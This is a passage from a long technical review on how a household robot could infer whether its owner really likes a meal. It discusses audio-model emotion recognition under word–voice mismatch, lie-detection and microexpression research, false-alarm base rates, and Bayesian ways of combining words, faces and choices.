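*Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models*, by Fengji Jing and Guy Laban, comes closer to that question. Its incongruence score uses the same three scales for the words and the voice: pleasantness, excitement and dominance. The score for the words averages their ratings from a dictionary, and a separate model rates the voice.

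Suppose the words "it's lovely" score 0.8, 0.1 and 0.3 on scales from −1 to 1, and the owner's voice scores −0.1, −0.4 and 0.1. The differences are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, so the distance between the words and the voice is √(0.81 + 0.25 + 0.04), or about 1.05. To turn that distance into a probability of conflict, the researchers fitted two overlapping bell curves to the distances in a large set of recordings, one for recordings where words and voice roughly agree and one for those where they conflict. If the second curve is three times as high as the first at 1.05, the probability of a conflict is 75%. These scores had a correlation of 0.65 with people's own judgements of mismatch, so they are useful but imperfect. Averaging over words also ignores grammar, so it can miss the "not" in "not lovely".

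Jing and Laban asked three language models that accept audio to name the speaker's emotion in three collections of speech: 1,287 scripted emotional sentences, lines from the television comedy *Friends*, and videos of people giving unscripted opinions. OpenAI's GPT-audio made more errors on mismatched recordings in all three collections. An increase of one standard deviation in the incongruence score raised the odds of an error by 25% for the scripted sentences, 20% for the opinions and 15% for *Friends*. For a model that is wrong 40% of the time, a 15% increase in the odds raises the error rate to about 43%.

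The drop was larger in some of the raw results. On a test set of roughly 130 scripted sentences, GPT-audio was right on 94% of the sentences where words and voice matched and 85% of those where they didn't, even though its instructions explained how to resolve a conflict.

The results for the other two models were less consistent. GLM-4-Voice changed over a third of its answers to the scripted sentences when it received the recording as well as the transcript, but its accuracy did not improve. On the *Friends* lines, adding the recording corrected a wrong answer from GPT-audio in almost a quarter of the mismatched cases. But it must also have turned many correct answers into wrong ones, because the model's overall accuracy was slightly lower with the sound.

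The researchers think the errors come from combining two channels that disagree. That explanation fits the scripted sentences best. With the unscripted opinions, a high incongruence score predicted errors just as well when GPT-audio had only the transcript, so some of those sentences may have been hard to interpret on their own.

They also trained three conventional classifiers on the scripted sentences, using only the six numbers that describe the words and voice. The classifiers were right 85 to 96% of the time and did better on mismatched sentences than matched ones. A contradiction can be informative if a system has learned what it usually means. If the owner says "lovely" in a bright voice after good dinners and in a flat voice after bad ones, then "lovely" in a flat voice is good evidence of a bad dinner.

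However, the classifiers had learned from correct answers, while the language models received only instructions. The collection also uses a fixed set of sentences, so the numbers for the words could have helped a classifier recognise a sentence from its training. The result shows that a mismatch does not have to cause errors, but it is weak evidence that a classifier would do as well with an owner's own remarks.

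Other researchers have found that audio models rely too much on words. Cho, Yoo and colleagues (2026) call this text dominance in *Who Wins the Conflict?*, though they tested it with facts, not emotions. For example, a model might hear a synthetic voice say that closed stations appear in a normal font, read that open stations do, and have to answer which stations do. When the text came last, Qwen2-Audio followed it about 70% of the time. When the recording came last, it followed the text and the recording about equally often. Ultravox followed the text 56 to 66% of the time in either order.

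The models still had the information in the recording. When the researchers disabled the parts of Qwen2-Audio that mattered most for processing text, the share of answers that followed the recording rose from 33% to 82% on one type of question. The study measures only which version a model follows, since neither version of the sentence is the true one. It also sets written text against a separate recording, whereas an owner's words and tone arrive in the same sound.

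Jing and Laban cite more direct evidence from Chen and colleagues, who found that audio models tend to go by the words when judging a speaker's emotion, and answer "neutral" when the words reveal little. A robot that did the same would take "it's lovely" as approval and learn almost nothing from "mm, lentils again", however the owner said it.

### Whose answer counts as right

A model's accuracy means different things in these studies because the researchers decided on the right answer in different ways.

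| Study | Where the right answer came from |
|---|---|
| Zuckerman and colleagues | The speaker, who had chosen someone they liked or disliked |
| Han and colleagues | A majority of three labels, which AI models proposed and people checked |
| Jing and Laban, scripted sentences | The emotion that the sentence was meant to express |
| Jing and Laban, unscripted opinions | The strongest emotion in the annotators' ratings |
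| Cho and colleagues | None, because the study measured only which input the model followed |

For CA-MER, Han and colleagues had the language model GPT-4o label the emotion in the picture and in the sound separately. Emotion-LLaMA then labelled the whole clip, and three people checked all the labels. When the picture and the sound disagreed, the researchers counted the one that matched the whole-clip label as correct. One of the models tested had therefore helped to produce the answers, subject to human correction. The researchers threw out clips in which all three labels differed, which may have removed some of the most ambiguous expressions.

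The man whose wife has amnesia is a character in a drama, so no one can ask him how he felt. For fiction, a careful viewer's interpretation may be the best answer available. The people in the opinion videos did have feelings, but the labels record what annotators saw and heard. If a smile swayed the annotators, it also affected the labels, and a model that was not swayed by the smile would score lower.

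Suppose the annotators label two recordings of the owner. In one, the owner hates the lentils but hides it well, and every annotator chooses "happy". In the other, the owner likes the stew but is exhausted, and the annotators judge by the drooping face and choose "sad". A model that agrees with them both times scores 100%, but a robot that planned dinner from those answers would serve the lentils again and stop making the stew.

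## How well hidden displeasure can be detected

An owner who hides their dislike of the lentils well enough to fool every annotator may still have shown it, perhaps in a brief grimace, an edge in the voice or a foot tapping under the table. If so, a robot with sensors sharper than human eyes and ears might detect it. Psychologists have looked for such signs for more than fifty years, mostly in people who were lying.

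### The leakage hypothesis

Ekman and Friesen's *Nonverbal Leakage and Clues to Deception* (1969) distinguishes two ways people give themselves away. Leakage reveals the hidden feeling, as when disgust at a stew flashes across a person's face. A deception clue shows only that the person is hiding something, as when a smile lasts too long.

Ekman and Friesen proposed that people leak most through the parts of the body they control least, and that their control over each part depends on how much other people notice it. The face moves quickly, can form many expressions and is nearly always visible. Others look at it and comment on it, so people learn to monitor it. Feet move slowly, furniture often hides them, and hardly anyone remarks on them. Hands fall in between. A liar should therefore fake mainly with the face and leak mainly through the legs and feet. One of their examples is a person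 who smiles pleasantly while tearing at a fingernail.

The face can also reveal hidden displeasure, because it reacts so fast that an expression may begin before the person can stop it. Ekman and Friesen called these brief expressions micro displays, now better known as microexpressions. Some are fragments of an expression that the person cut short, and others are complete but last only a fraction of a second. Ekman and Friesen thought untrained observers would usually miss them.

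The leakage hypothesis applies only when at least one person cares a good deal about whether the deception succeeds, and it explicitly excludes white lies. Deception should also be hardest when the listener wants to uncover it and easiest when the listener would rather not. Two students who act relaxed after a difficult exam, and tacitly agree not to mention their fears, can easily deceive each other. Polite praise at a dinner party is similar. A robot trying to detect displeasure is a less cooperative listener than a dinner host, but its owner still has little at stake, so the hypothesis gives no strong reason to expect leakage when the owner politely praises a disappointing lentil stew.

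### Dislike in the face and the voice

The students whom Zuckerman and colleagues recorded are fairly comparable to an owner who hides displeasure. The table separates their honest descriptions from those in which they hid or faked their feelings. The judges knew that some students were doing this. As before, each number is the average liking rating for liked people minus the average for disliked people.

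| What the student was doing | Judges saw only the face | Judges heard only the tone of voice |
|---|---|---|
| Describing their feelings honestly | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| Trying not to reveal their feelings | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Pretending to feel the opposite | 0.03 | 0.14 |

An owner who hates the stew but smiles and says "it's lovely" is doing what the students in the bottom row did. The judges could tell almost nothing about whom these students liked from their faces, and only slightly more from their voices. The leakage hypothesis predicts this if people control their voices less well than their faces. But 0.14 is a tiny difference on a nine-point scale, and across the whole experiment the voice's advantage in revealing liking was too small to rule out chance.

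The judges also had to say whether each student was being honest, hiding something or faking. Guessing would have been right 33% of the time. The judges were right 41% of the time from the tone of voice and 38% from the face, though the face result could have been luck.

This suggests that looking harder may not reveal a polite diner's displeasure. However, the judges were undergraduates watching at normal speed, and there may have been signs in the faces of the students they watched that none of the judges noticed.

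### Microexpressions

Stephen Porter and Leanne ten Brinke looked for microexpressions frame by frame in a 2008 experiment, *Reading Between the Lies*. They showed people disgusting, sad, frightening, happy and neutral pictures, and had them respond with either a genuine expression or a false one. Only about 2% of the 697 expressions contained a microexpression. None of these covered the whole face, and some occurred during genuine expressions.

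Suppose the owner masks displeasure at 20 of every 100 dinners and shows a microexpression at 2% of those dinners. A robot with a perfect high-speed camera would see one of these microexpressions about once every 250 dinners. It would also see others at dinners where the owner had nothing to hide.

Porter and ten Brinke found other signs of masking. When people masked one emotion with another, they blinked more, and their faces showed more traces of emotions that did not belong to the mask. These traces usually lasted longer than a microexpression. So Ekman and Friesen were right that a mask can be imperfect, but microexpressions are too rare to be much use for detecting one.

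Training people to spot microexpressions, which flash briefly across the face, does not seem to help them detect lies. In a 2019 experiment, Sarah Jordan and colleagues gave some volunteers a commercial course in recognising microexpressions, gave others a bogus course and left the rest untrained. Those who took the real course judged videos of liars and truth tellers no better than the others, and accuracy across the groups was slightly below chance.

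### How often people catch a lie

There is far more evidence on lies in general than on masked emotions. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined 206 reports in which 24,483 people tried to tell lies from truths without special equipment or training. On average they were right 54% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They correctly identified 61.34% of truths but only 47.55% of lies, because they tended to believe what they heard.

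Bond and DePaulo estimated that typical studies differed in accuracy by only about 4.5 percentage points, after allowing for chance differences between groups of observers. Police officers, judges, psychiatrists and other supposed experts did no better than students when both groups judged the same people.

Whether people could see or hear the speaker mattered more. They were right about 54% of the time with both picture and sound, 53% with sound alone and 50.5% with the picture alone. They did better with a written transcript than with silent video. When they could see only the face, they rated liars and truth tellers as almost equally honest. Judges who saw only the body did no better than those who saw only the face, so the results did not support the leakage hypothesis that the legs and feet reveal more. However, Zuckerman and colleagues cite an earlier summary of four studies in which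 the body did reveal more than the face, and Bond and DePaulo consider the question largely untested.

These results could arise because people look for the wrong signs, such as shifty eyes, or because there are few good signs to find. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) compared the signs that sway people's judgments with the signs that actually accompany lies, and found that the main problem was that the signs of lying are weak. That limits how much a robot could gain by copying a more attentive human judge.

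### Weak signs, alone and combined

Bella DePaulo and her colleagues reviewed 158 possible signs of lying in 2003, including eye contact, smiling and agreement between words and behaviour. Most had no connection with lying, and the rest generally had a weak one. Ekman says smiles did poorly as a sign because most researchers had counted them all as one category. But the eye wrinkles he hoped would separate felt smiles from false ones have also proved a weak guide.

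Some popular signs of lying may actually suggest honesty. Neuroscience News' *Clues That Suggest People Are Lying May Be Deceptive* describes a University of Edinburgh experiment in which pairs of people played a game that involved lying. Listeners took hesitations and certain hand gestures as signs of a lie, but speakers produced them more often when telling the truth, apparently because liars suppressed them. Someone who pauses before saying "it's lovely" may therefore be sincere.

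Even the weak connections in published research may be exaggerated. Timothy Luke argues in *Lessons From Pinocchio* (2019) that small studies and selective publication have inflated many of them. Suppose liars fidget more than truth tellers by a tenth of a standard deviation. A study with 20 liars and 20 truth tellers would need to find a difference of about 0.64 standard deviations to be statistically significant. If journals publish only significant results, every published study of that size will make the difference look at least six times as large as it is. Luke used simulations to show how much of the literature could have come about this way.

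Instead of relying on one sign, a robot could measure dozens and add them up, giving more weight to the better ones. Hartwig and Bond (2014), in *Lie Detection from Multiple Cues*, collected 144 sets of liars and truth tellers for whom researchers had combined signs this way, using from 2 to 255 of them. On average, the combined score had a correlation of 0.52 with whether the person was lying, compared with 0.43 for the strongest single sign in each study, so the other signs added only a little.

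The correlation of 0.52 overstates the method's accuracy because researchers chose the weights after they knew who was lying, so the weights partly fit chance patterns in the data. Hartwig and Bond estimated that the correlation would fall to 0.42 for new statements. At that level, the average lie and the average truth are about 0.93 standard deviations apart on the combined score, and a cut-off halfway between them would classify about 68% of statements correctly.

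The formulas' 68% accuracy is much better than the 54% people achieve, which suggests that behaviour contains information people fail to use. Published and unpublished studies did not differ, which is some evidence against selective publication having produced the result. But 68% is a calculation of how well the formulas should perform, and most researchers never tested theirs on new people. Timothy Levine, who studies deception, complains that researchers studying such signs too often fit a model to one set of data without testing it on another.

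UBC's *Why spotting a liar can be harder than you think* describes Leanne ten Brinke's 2012 study of people who appealed on television for the return of a missing relative, some of whom had murdered that relative. A raised eyebrow, a smile, fewer words and more tentative language together distinguished the liars from the truth tellers with 90% accuracy. When ten Brinke later applied the same signs to new appeals, their accuracy was no better than chance.

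### High stakes and better questions

Defenders of the leakage hypothesis object that most experiments use trivial lies. In *Why do not we catch liars*, Ekman argues that only high stakes arouse the fear, guilt or excitement that can betray a liar. He adds that strong emotions can disrupt a liar's thinking and make the story evasive or implausible.

Bond and DePaulo found 20 studies that varied how much people wanted to be believed, and lies from motivated people were slightly easier to detect. But this advantage disappeared when they compared across all the studies. Motivated people also looked less honest on silent video whether or not they were lying, perhaps because an innocent suspect can be as frightened as a guilty one. Viewers believed 47% of motivated speakers, compared with 54% of unmotivated ones.

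Hartwig and Bond tested the objection that leakage needs high stakes, using combined signs instead of human judges. Their collection included 16 groups with very strong reasons to lie, most of whom were covering up a crime. The correlation was 0.55 for these groups and 0.54 for people with no special motivation. Strong emotion made no reliable difference either. Sixteen groups are not many, though, and a striking result from ten Brinke's study of television appeals, where the stakes were also high, failed to repeat. If leakage does need high stakes, an owner hiding a dislike of the lentils should leak less than the liars in most experiments, which would make the robot's task harder.

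Changing what the judge does is more promising. Hartwig and Bond note a series of experiments in which strategic questions made the differences between liars and truth tellers clearer. Levine thinks the amount of detail is probably the best documented sign, with liars giving less on average. Verschuere, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection*, told some judges to ignore everything except how detailed a statement was. These judges could tell lies from truths, while those who used their intuition performed at chance.

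The sign they used was in the words, so it is hard to detect when a person says little. "It's lovely" is short whether the owner means it or not. "The cumin works, and I'd have it again on Friday" would be better evidence, but people rarely volunteer that much about a weekday dinner.

### Software that looks for lies

Hartwig and Bond excluded machine learning, which can pick up patterns that psychologists didn't think to measure. In a well-known early attempt, *Deception Detection using Real-life Trial Data* (2015), Verónica Pérez-Rosas and colleagues trained programs on 121 short clips from real trials, about half of them deceptive. The programs were right 60 to 75% of the time, depending on which features they used, and the best did better than human judges.

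Two things make that result hard to interpret. The researchers labelled the clips as truthful or deceptive largely from the trial outcomes, so they would have labelled an honest denial a lie if the speaker was wrongly convicted. Some people also appeared in more than one clip, so a program could do well by recognising the face of someone labelled a liar in a clip it was trained on.

Zhe Wu and colleagues addressed the second problem in 2018 by testing their program only on people it had never seen. Given one deceptive clip and one truthful clip, it scored the deceptive one higher about 88% of the time. Adding human annotations of brief facial expressions raised this to about 92%, which is better evidence for facial leakage than most human judges have provided.

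But every clip came from a trial. A program could use anything that tends to differ between convicted defendants and credible witnesses, such as where they sit, how the camera frames them or how miserable they look. None of these differences would help it in a kitchen. Testing on new people in the same setting is necessary, because Ten Brinke's signs failed that test. But a dinner robot would also need a test in homes, with owners who later say in private what they thought of the food.

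General-purpose AI models that accept video and sound avoid this problem because nobody has to train them on a small set of trials. David Markowitz and Timothy Levine tested one, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, in *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments* (2025). It did best with people describing their feelings about friends, much as the students did in Zuckerman and colleagues' experiment. On these descriptions, it was right about 58% of the time and classified most of them as truthful. When judging interviews about cheating in a game, it labeled more than three quarters of the people liars.

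Today's models are several generations newer than that one and may well do better. The change between the two tests would still worry a developer, because it suggests that the model responded to the kind of situation as well as to the person. A model that labels more statements as lies in interrogations than in friendly chats has learned something sensible about where lies are common, but it would probably label nearly every "it's lovely" at a dinner table as sincere.

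### When most praise is sincere

Nearly all the experiments used equal numbers of lies and truths. Displeasure is probably rarer than that at meals where the cook knows the owner's tastes, so a much larger share of a detector's warnings would be false alarms.

Suppose the owner reacts pleasantly to 100 dinners but is hiding displeasure at 20 of them. The people in Bond and DePaulo's review correctly identified 47% of lies and 61% of truths, with both rates rounded down. A detector with those rates would flag 9.4 of the 20 insincere reactions and 39% of the 80 sincere ones, or 31.2. Of its 40.6 flags, 23% would be right, compared with 20% if it flagged reactions at random.

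| Hidden displeasure it recognises | Sincere reactions it recognises | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 47% | 61% | 9.4 | 31.2 | 23% |
| 68% | 68% | 13.6 | 25.6 | 35% |
| 75% | 75% | 15 | 20 | 43% |
| 90% | 90% | 18 | 8 | 69% |

The second row uses Hartwig and Bond's estimate for combined signs. Even in the third row, which matches the best of the early courtroom programs, most flags are false alarms. A robot that dropped every flagged recipe would drop 20 dinners its owner enjoyed along with 15 they didn't.

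The robot could flag only the most suspicious reactions, but this would help only a little if the detector is weak. Bond and DePaulo report that people separate lies from truths by 0.24 standard deviations. A detector with that ability, set to flag 5% of sincere reactions, would catch about 8% of the hidden displeasure. It would correctly flag 1.6 of the 20 bad dinners, miss the rest, and raise 4 false alarms, so 29% of its flags would be right.

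Knowing more about when people hide displeasure can help as much as a better detector. If the owner conceals displeasure at half the dinners with guests, the same human-level flags would be right 55% of the time at those dinners. Nearly all of that improvement comes from knowing that guests are present rather than from reading the owner's face.

### A diner is not a suspect

These figures come from research on lies, but an owner can hide disgust without saying anything false, for instance by smiling and thanking the robot for cooking. Bond and DePaulo also excluded studies in which people judged emotions, including concealed ones. Hartwig and Bond did include 23 groups who lied about their feelings, attitudes or opinions, and combined signs detected those lies about as well as lies about facts. The comparison is therefore reasonable when an owner says "it's lovely", but less so when the owner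 only smiles.

A polite diner may also feel less emotion that could give a lie away. A book chapter from the National Academies points out that the search for nonverbal signs of lying assumes people enter a different psychological state when they knowingly deceive. A suspect who might go to prison probably does, but an owner who has said "it's lovely" after many dinners may say it again with no guilt, no fear and hardly any thought. Bond and DePaulo found that prepared lies were somewhat harder to detect than unprepared ones, and polite praise for a meal is well rehearsed. On the other hand, an owner with so little at stake may not bother to hide their displeasure well.

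The robot's great advantage is that it sees the same person every day. In experiments that tested the effect of familiarity directly, people who had already seen a speaker were right 56% of the time, compared with 52% for people who had not. The first group had seen the speaker for only a few minutes, far less than a robot would see its owner over a year of dinners. In that time, the robot could learn that its owner always smiles flatly on Mondays, which a stranger in a laboratory would not know.

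It could also combine evidence from many servings of the same dish. With the detector that is right 68% of the time, each flag multiplies the odds that the owner is hiding displeasure by 0.68/0.32, or about 2.1. If the odds start at 1 to 4, a probability of 20%, one flag raises the probability to 35%. Three flags in a row for the lentil stew raise the odds to about 2.4 to 1, a probability of 71%.

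This calculation assumes that the owner feels the same about the stew each time and that the detector's mistakes are independent. The second assumption is doubtful. If the owner has a naturally flat smile, or if the robot cooks the stew on days when the owner is tired, the detector may make the same mistake three times, and the robot will become confident of something false. Observing more dinners reduces the effect of random errors but doesn't correct a persistent misreading of one person.

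Outside the laboratory, people seldom catch lies by watching the liar. Bond and DePaulo cite research in which people recalled how they had discovered a lie. They mostly learned the truth days, weeks or months later, from other people or from physical evidence. A dinner robot has physical evidence whenever it clears the table. If the owner leaves half a bowl of lentil stew on three separate evenings, the leftovers may be better evidence of dislike than any facial expression, though a very polite owner will finish even a stew they dislike.

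## Combining words and faces into one estimate

A robot may learn something useful from its owner's face and praise together, even if it learns only a little from each. How much it learns depends on how it combines them, and the simplest rule gives wrong estimates when owners are polite.

### Counting good manners twice

That rule is Bayes' rule with an added assumption, that the channels are independent given approval. In other words, among the dinners an owner likes, smiles are equally common whether or not the owner also praises the food, and the same holds among the dinners they dislike. The robot can then deal with each channel separately and multiply the results:

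odds after = odds before × P(words | liked) / P(words | disliked) × P(face | liked) / P(face | disliked)

Politeness breaks the assumption because it affects both words and faces. An owner who dislikes the stew is more likely to praise it and to smile when guests are listening. Suppose half of all dinners take place in a frank setting, such as a weekday evening alone with the robot, and half in a polite one. The owner likes half the dinners in each setting and reacts as follows.

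| Setting | Praises a dinner they like | Praises one they dislike | Smiles at a dinner they like | Smiles at one they dislike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | 90% | 10% | 80% | 20% |
| Polite | 95% | 80% | 90% | 80% |

A robot that ignores the setting uses the averages. Its owner praises 92.5% of the dinners they like and 45% of the others, so praise multiplies the odds that they like a dinner by about 2.1. The owner smiles at 85% of the dinners they like and 50% of the others, so a smile multiplies the odds by 1.7. If the robot starts at even odds, praise with a smile raises them to about 3.5 to 1, a probability of 78%.

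A robot that models the setting multiplies the probabilities of praise and a smile within each setting, then averages the results across settings. In the frank setting, the owner both praises and smiles at 72% of the dinners they like (0.9 × 0.8) and 2% of those they dislike (0.1 × 0.2). In the polite setting, the figures are 85.5% and 64%. The averages are about 79% and 33%, which makes the probability of approval 70%.

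| What the owner does | Setting ignored | Setting modelled but unknown | Known to be frank | Known to be polite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praises (face not seen) | 67% | 67% | 90% | 54% |
| Praises with a smile | 78% | 70% | 97% | 57% |
| Praises without a smile | 38% | 53% | 69% | 37% |

When the channels agree, the robot that ignores the setting becomes too confident. After hearing praise, it raises its estimate that the owner likes the food by 11 percentage points when it also sees a smile, but the smile justifies a rise of only about 3. Praise and a smile often occur together because the owner is being polite to guests, and this robot counts them as two independent signs of liking the food.

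The error is larger when the words and face disagree. The robot that ignores the setting treats a missing smile as strong evidence of dislike, and its estimate drops to 38%, so it would probably stop making the stew. But a straight face also suggests that the owner is not being polite, which makes the praise stronger evidence of approval. These two effects nearly cancel out, so the other robot's estimate is 53%, close to where it started.

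That 53% combines two situations. The same words and straight face mean a 69% chance that the owner liked the stew if they are alone and speaking frankly, but a 37% chance if they are entertaining guests. As with hidden displeasure, it helps the robot to know whether guests are present.

The percentages in this example are invented, and a real robot would have to estimate them. Rational speech act models could supply the percentages for the words, but they do not cover faces.

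### Sight, touch and sound

Psychologists of perception studied fusion long before roboticists did. In an experiment published in 2002, Marc Ernst and Martin Banks had people judge the height of a ridge they could see and feel. People's judgements came close to a weighted average, in which each sense counts in proportion to its reliability (one divided by the variance of its errors). If sight is typically off by 1 millimetre and touch by 2, sight gets four times the weight, so a ridge that looks 55 millimetres high and feels 60 should seem 56. When the experimenters made the picture noisier, people relied more on touch.

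Averaging makes sense there because both senses are measuring the same ridge. Konrad Körding and colleagues studied cases where two signals may come from different events, such as a flash and a beep from slightly different directions. In their 2007 model, the observer first estimates how likely it is that the signals have the same cause, and blends them only to that extent. People's answers fitted this model well.

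An owner's words and face may be about different things, as when they talk about the stew while reacting to a message on their phone. When the frank owner praised the stew without smiling, the robot estimated a 69% chance that they liked it. If there is an even chance that the owner's face has nothing to do with the food, and they smile half the time when it doesn't, the straight face is weaker evidence of dislike and the estimate rises to 83%.

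Approval is harder to infer than the height of a ridge for two reasons. The words and the face may have different causes, or they may share a cause that is the owner's manners rather than the stew. The kind of weighted average Ernst and Banks found addresses neither problem.

### Reading a gambler's face

Ong, Zaki and Goodman (2015), in *Affective cognition*, applied the same approach to emotion. They wanted to know how an observer combines a person's face f with the outcome o of something that has just happened to them, in order to judge an emotion e. Their formula is:

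P(e | o, f) ∝ P(e | f) × P(e | o) / P(e)

Dividing by P(e), the probability of the emotion before the observer sees or hears anything, avoids counting that background knowledge twice. Suppose the owner likes 80% of dinners. Judging from the words alone, the robot puts the chance that they liked this one at 90%, and judging from the face alone, at 60%. As odds, 80% is 4 to 1, 90% is 9 to 1, and 60% is 1.5 to 1. Multiplying 9 by 1.5 and dividing by 4 gives about 3.4 to 1, or 77%. Without the division the answer would be 93%, even though the face should lower the estimate, because 60% is below the owner's usual 80%.

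In Ong and colleagues' main test of the formula, 465 people watched a character spin a wheel with three possible cash prizes. Sometimes they saw only the prize, sometimes only the character's computer-generated face, and sometimes both. They then rated how strongly the character felt each of eight emotions. The researchers used the ratings from the prize alone and the face alone to predict the ratings when people saw both. The formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.81 with people's judgements, compared with 0.73 for predictions from the face alone and 0.69 from the prize alone.

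The researchers paired faces and prizes at random, so some characters scowled after winning the largest prize and others beamed after winning the smallest. In these cases people leaned towards whichever cue was positive. Ong and colleagues explained this without a special rule, because the formula gives more weight to a less ambiguous cue. People agreed more closely about what a happy face or a big prize meant than about what an unhappy face or a small prize meant.

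Relying heavily on smiles would be a mistake at dinner. A gambler reacting to a wheel has no reason to smile at a small prize out of politeness, but a dinner guest does have a reason to smile politely, so positive signals are the ones people fake most often at the table. The formula doesn't account for this, because it measures only how clearly a smile looks like happiness, not how reliably it indicates happiness.

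In another experiment, 150 people read a word that the character had supposedly said, such as "awesome", "meh" or "dang". The formula again did better than the word alone, with a correlation of 0.73 against 0.57, but only slightly better than the prize alone, at 0.67. People who read only "dang" rated the character's happiness at 2.7 out of 9, while one of the larger prizes, shown by itself, got 8.2. When the character said "dang" after winning that prize, the rating rose to 8.8, presumably because people took the word as delighted exaggeration. The formula can't account for this because it fixes the meaning of each cue before combining them, so the prize can't change what "dang" means. It has the same problem with a sarcastic "it's lovely" about burnt stew, where the context turns a positive word negative.

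All these experiments test how well a formula reproduces observers' opinions. The gambler had no actual feelings to compare those opinions with. *Knowledge-based Emotion Recognition using Large Language Models* (2024) extends the formula to automatic face-reading in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate with or betray the other, but the target is still what informed human observers would say.

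Even as a description of observers, the Bayesian formula does little or no better than a plain average. Ortega, Murai and Whitney (2025), in *Integration of affective cues in context-rich and dynamic scenes varies across individuals*, had people rate the emotions of someone in a video when they could see only the person, only the surroundings, or both. Across groups of viewers, a plain average of the first two ratings predicted the third at least as well as a Bayesian formula that gave more weight to the clearer cue. For moving video, the correlations were 0.91 for the average and 0.89 for the formula. When 124 people each did all three tasks, the formula predicted individuals' ratings only slightly better (0.596 against 0.589), and the average fitted some viewers better. People evidently use both the person and the setting but differ in how they weigh them, so a designer has little reason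 to treat the way people combine cues as the standard to copy.

### Confidence in what the owner meant

Some robots already weigh one channel against another, based on how confident their software is that it recognized each signal, which is unrelated to the person's sincerity. In *Multi-modal Feedback for Affordance-driven Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, Cruz, Parisi and Wermter (2018) used spoken commands and hand gestures to teach a simulated robot to wipe a table. If the speech software was 90% confident that it had heard "go left" and the gesture software was 60% confident that it had seen "go right", the robot followed "go left", but with reduced confidence. The system adds the two confidence values when the channels agree and subtracts one from the other when they disagree, then converts the result to a common scale. The robot could ignore advice if the confidence fell below a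 minimum. Robots that received both channels learned faster than those with speech or gestures alone.

This is sensible for commands, because the person wants the robot to go one way and a mismatch usually means that the software misheard or misread something. With approval, the person's words and face may really disagree, even if the software identifies both perfectly. A speech recogniser could be 99% confident that the owner said "it's lovely", but that is no evidence that the owner meant it. Cruz and colleagues similarly note that their own system's confidence shows whether the robot understood the advice, not whether the advice was good. They handled bad advice separately, by letting the robot disregard a command if it predicted that obeying would make the task impossible to finish.

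### Words and gestures as choices

Reward-rational choice, Jeon and colleagues' general model, lets a robot compare very different kinds of feedback on the same scale of reward, because each option a person can choose stands for something the robot might do. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a spoken instruction, which stands for all the robot behaviours that would fit it.

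Suppose the robot offers a second ladle of stew and the owner puts a hand over the bowl. More stew is worth +1 to an owner who likes it and −1 to one who doesn't, and going without is worth 0 to both. If β, which measures how reliably people choose the better option, is 1, an owner who likes the stew covers the bowl with probability 1/(1 + e), or 27%, and one who dislikes it does so with probability 73%. If the robot starts from even odds, the gesture lowers its estimate of the chance that the owner likes the stew to 27%. Suppose the owner also said "it's lovely", which they say after 90% of the dinners they like and 30% of the others. The praise multiplies the odds by three and the gesture divides them by about 2.7, so the robot's estimate is 52%.

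But the robot still has to guess the options correctly, and an owner who is full will turn down more stew even if they love it.

Faces fit the scheme less well than words and gestures do. A flash of disgust is hardly a choice. A polite smile may be one, but the owner is choosing between a pleasant evening and an awkward one, neither of which corresponds to a recipe. To use the smile, a designer has to decide which robot behaviour it stands for, and the owner may not have had any in mind.

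Jeon and colleagues also suggested learning from a person's choice of which kind of feedback to give, which they called a meta-choice. This could help identify compliments given out of politeness. Suppose an owner normally rates dinners privately in an app, but gives the lentil stew no rating and compliments it warmly in front of other people who admire the cook. The missing rating is a hint that the owner gave the compliment for the sake of the people present.

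Reward-rational choice doesn't require the robot to assume that channels are independent. A designer can add the setting as another unknown, as in the example with frank and polite dinners. But that works only for influences the designer has thought of. The owner may also smile because of the wine or say little because of a sore throat, and any missing influence makes the robot's model of people misspecified.

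### When one of the models is wrong

Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, treat some such error as nearly unavoidable and ask what a robot should do when two sources contradict each other. In their example, Alice says that she wants avocado toast but almost always eats cake. A method that learns from language will assign a very high probability to her preferring toast, and one that learns from her past choices will assign a very high probability to her preferring cake. She may have mentioned toast to impress her friends, or she may be trying to eat better and keep giving in, but in either case at least one method is wrong despite its high confidence.

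Multiplying the two sources' probabilities can then produce nonsense. Suppose Alice most wants toast, cake or pasta, and all three were equally likely beforehand. The language method gives toast 94.9%, pasta 5% and cake 0.1%. The other method gives cake 94.9%, pasta 5% and toast 0.1%. Multiplying gives toast and cake about 0.00095 each, and pasta 0.0025. When these are rescaled to add up to 100%, pasta gets 57%. Alice has neither asked for pasta nor chosen it. It comes out ahead only because both methods gave it a small probability, while toast and cake each got almost none from one of them.

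The two methods most likely disagree because one of them is wrong about Alice, though 57% would be the right answer if both were accurate. Krasheninnikov and colleagues therefore want the robot to respond by becoming less certain. It keeps a range of possible rewards, acts on them cautiously, and expects to learn more later. The researchers set out four requirements, or desiderata, for that range.

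The range should allow for each source being right about some things and wrong about others. An owner's words might be a good guide to how much salt they want but a bad guide to whether they like lentils, and their leftovers might be the reverse. A robot that can rely on only one source would get either the salt or the lentils wrong.

The combined estimate should also include compromises between what the words and the face suggest. Krasheninnikov and colleagues describe an assistant booking a flight for Alice, who says she wants the shortest one but usually buys the cheapest. The options are $1 for nine hours, $2 for five, $6 for two and $9 for one. If an hour of Alice's time is worth $1 to her, the $2 flight is best, and if it is worth $2, the $6 flight is best. The assistant should therefore treat all four flights as possible choices and ask her.

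Where the sources agree on what to do, the range should mostly match them. For example, if everything the owner has said and done suggests using soap on the dishes, the robot should not keep asking about soap. Where the sources support different behaviours, each behaviour should get a similar share of the range, so that one source does not dominate just because its numbers are larger.

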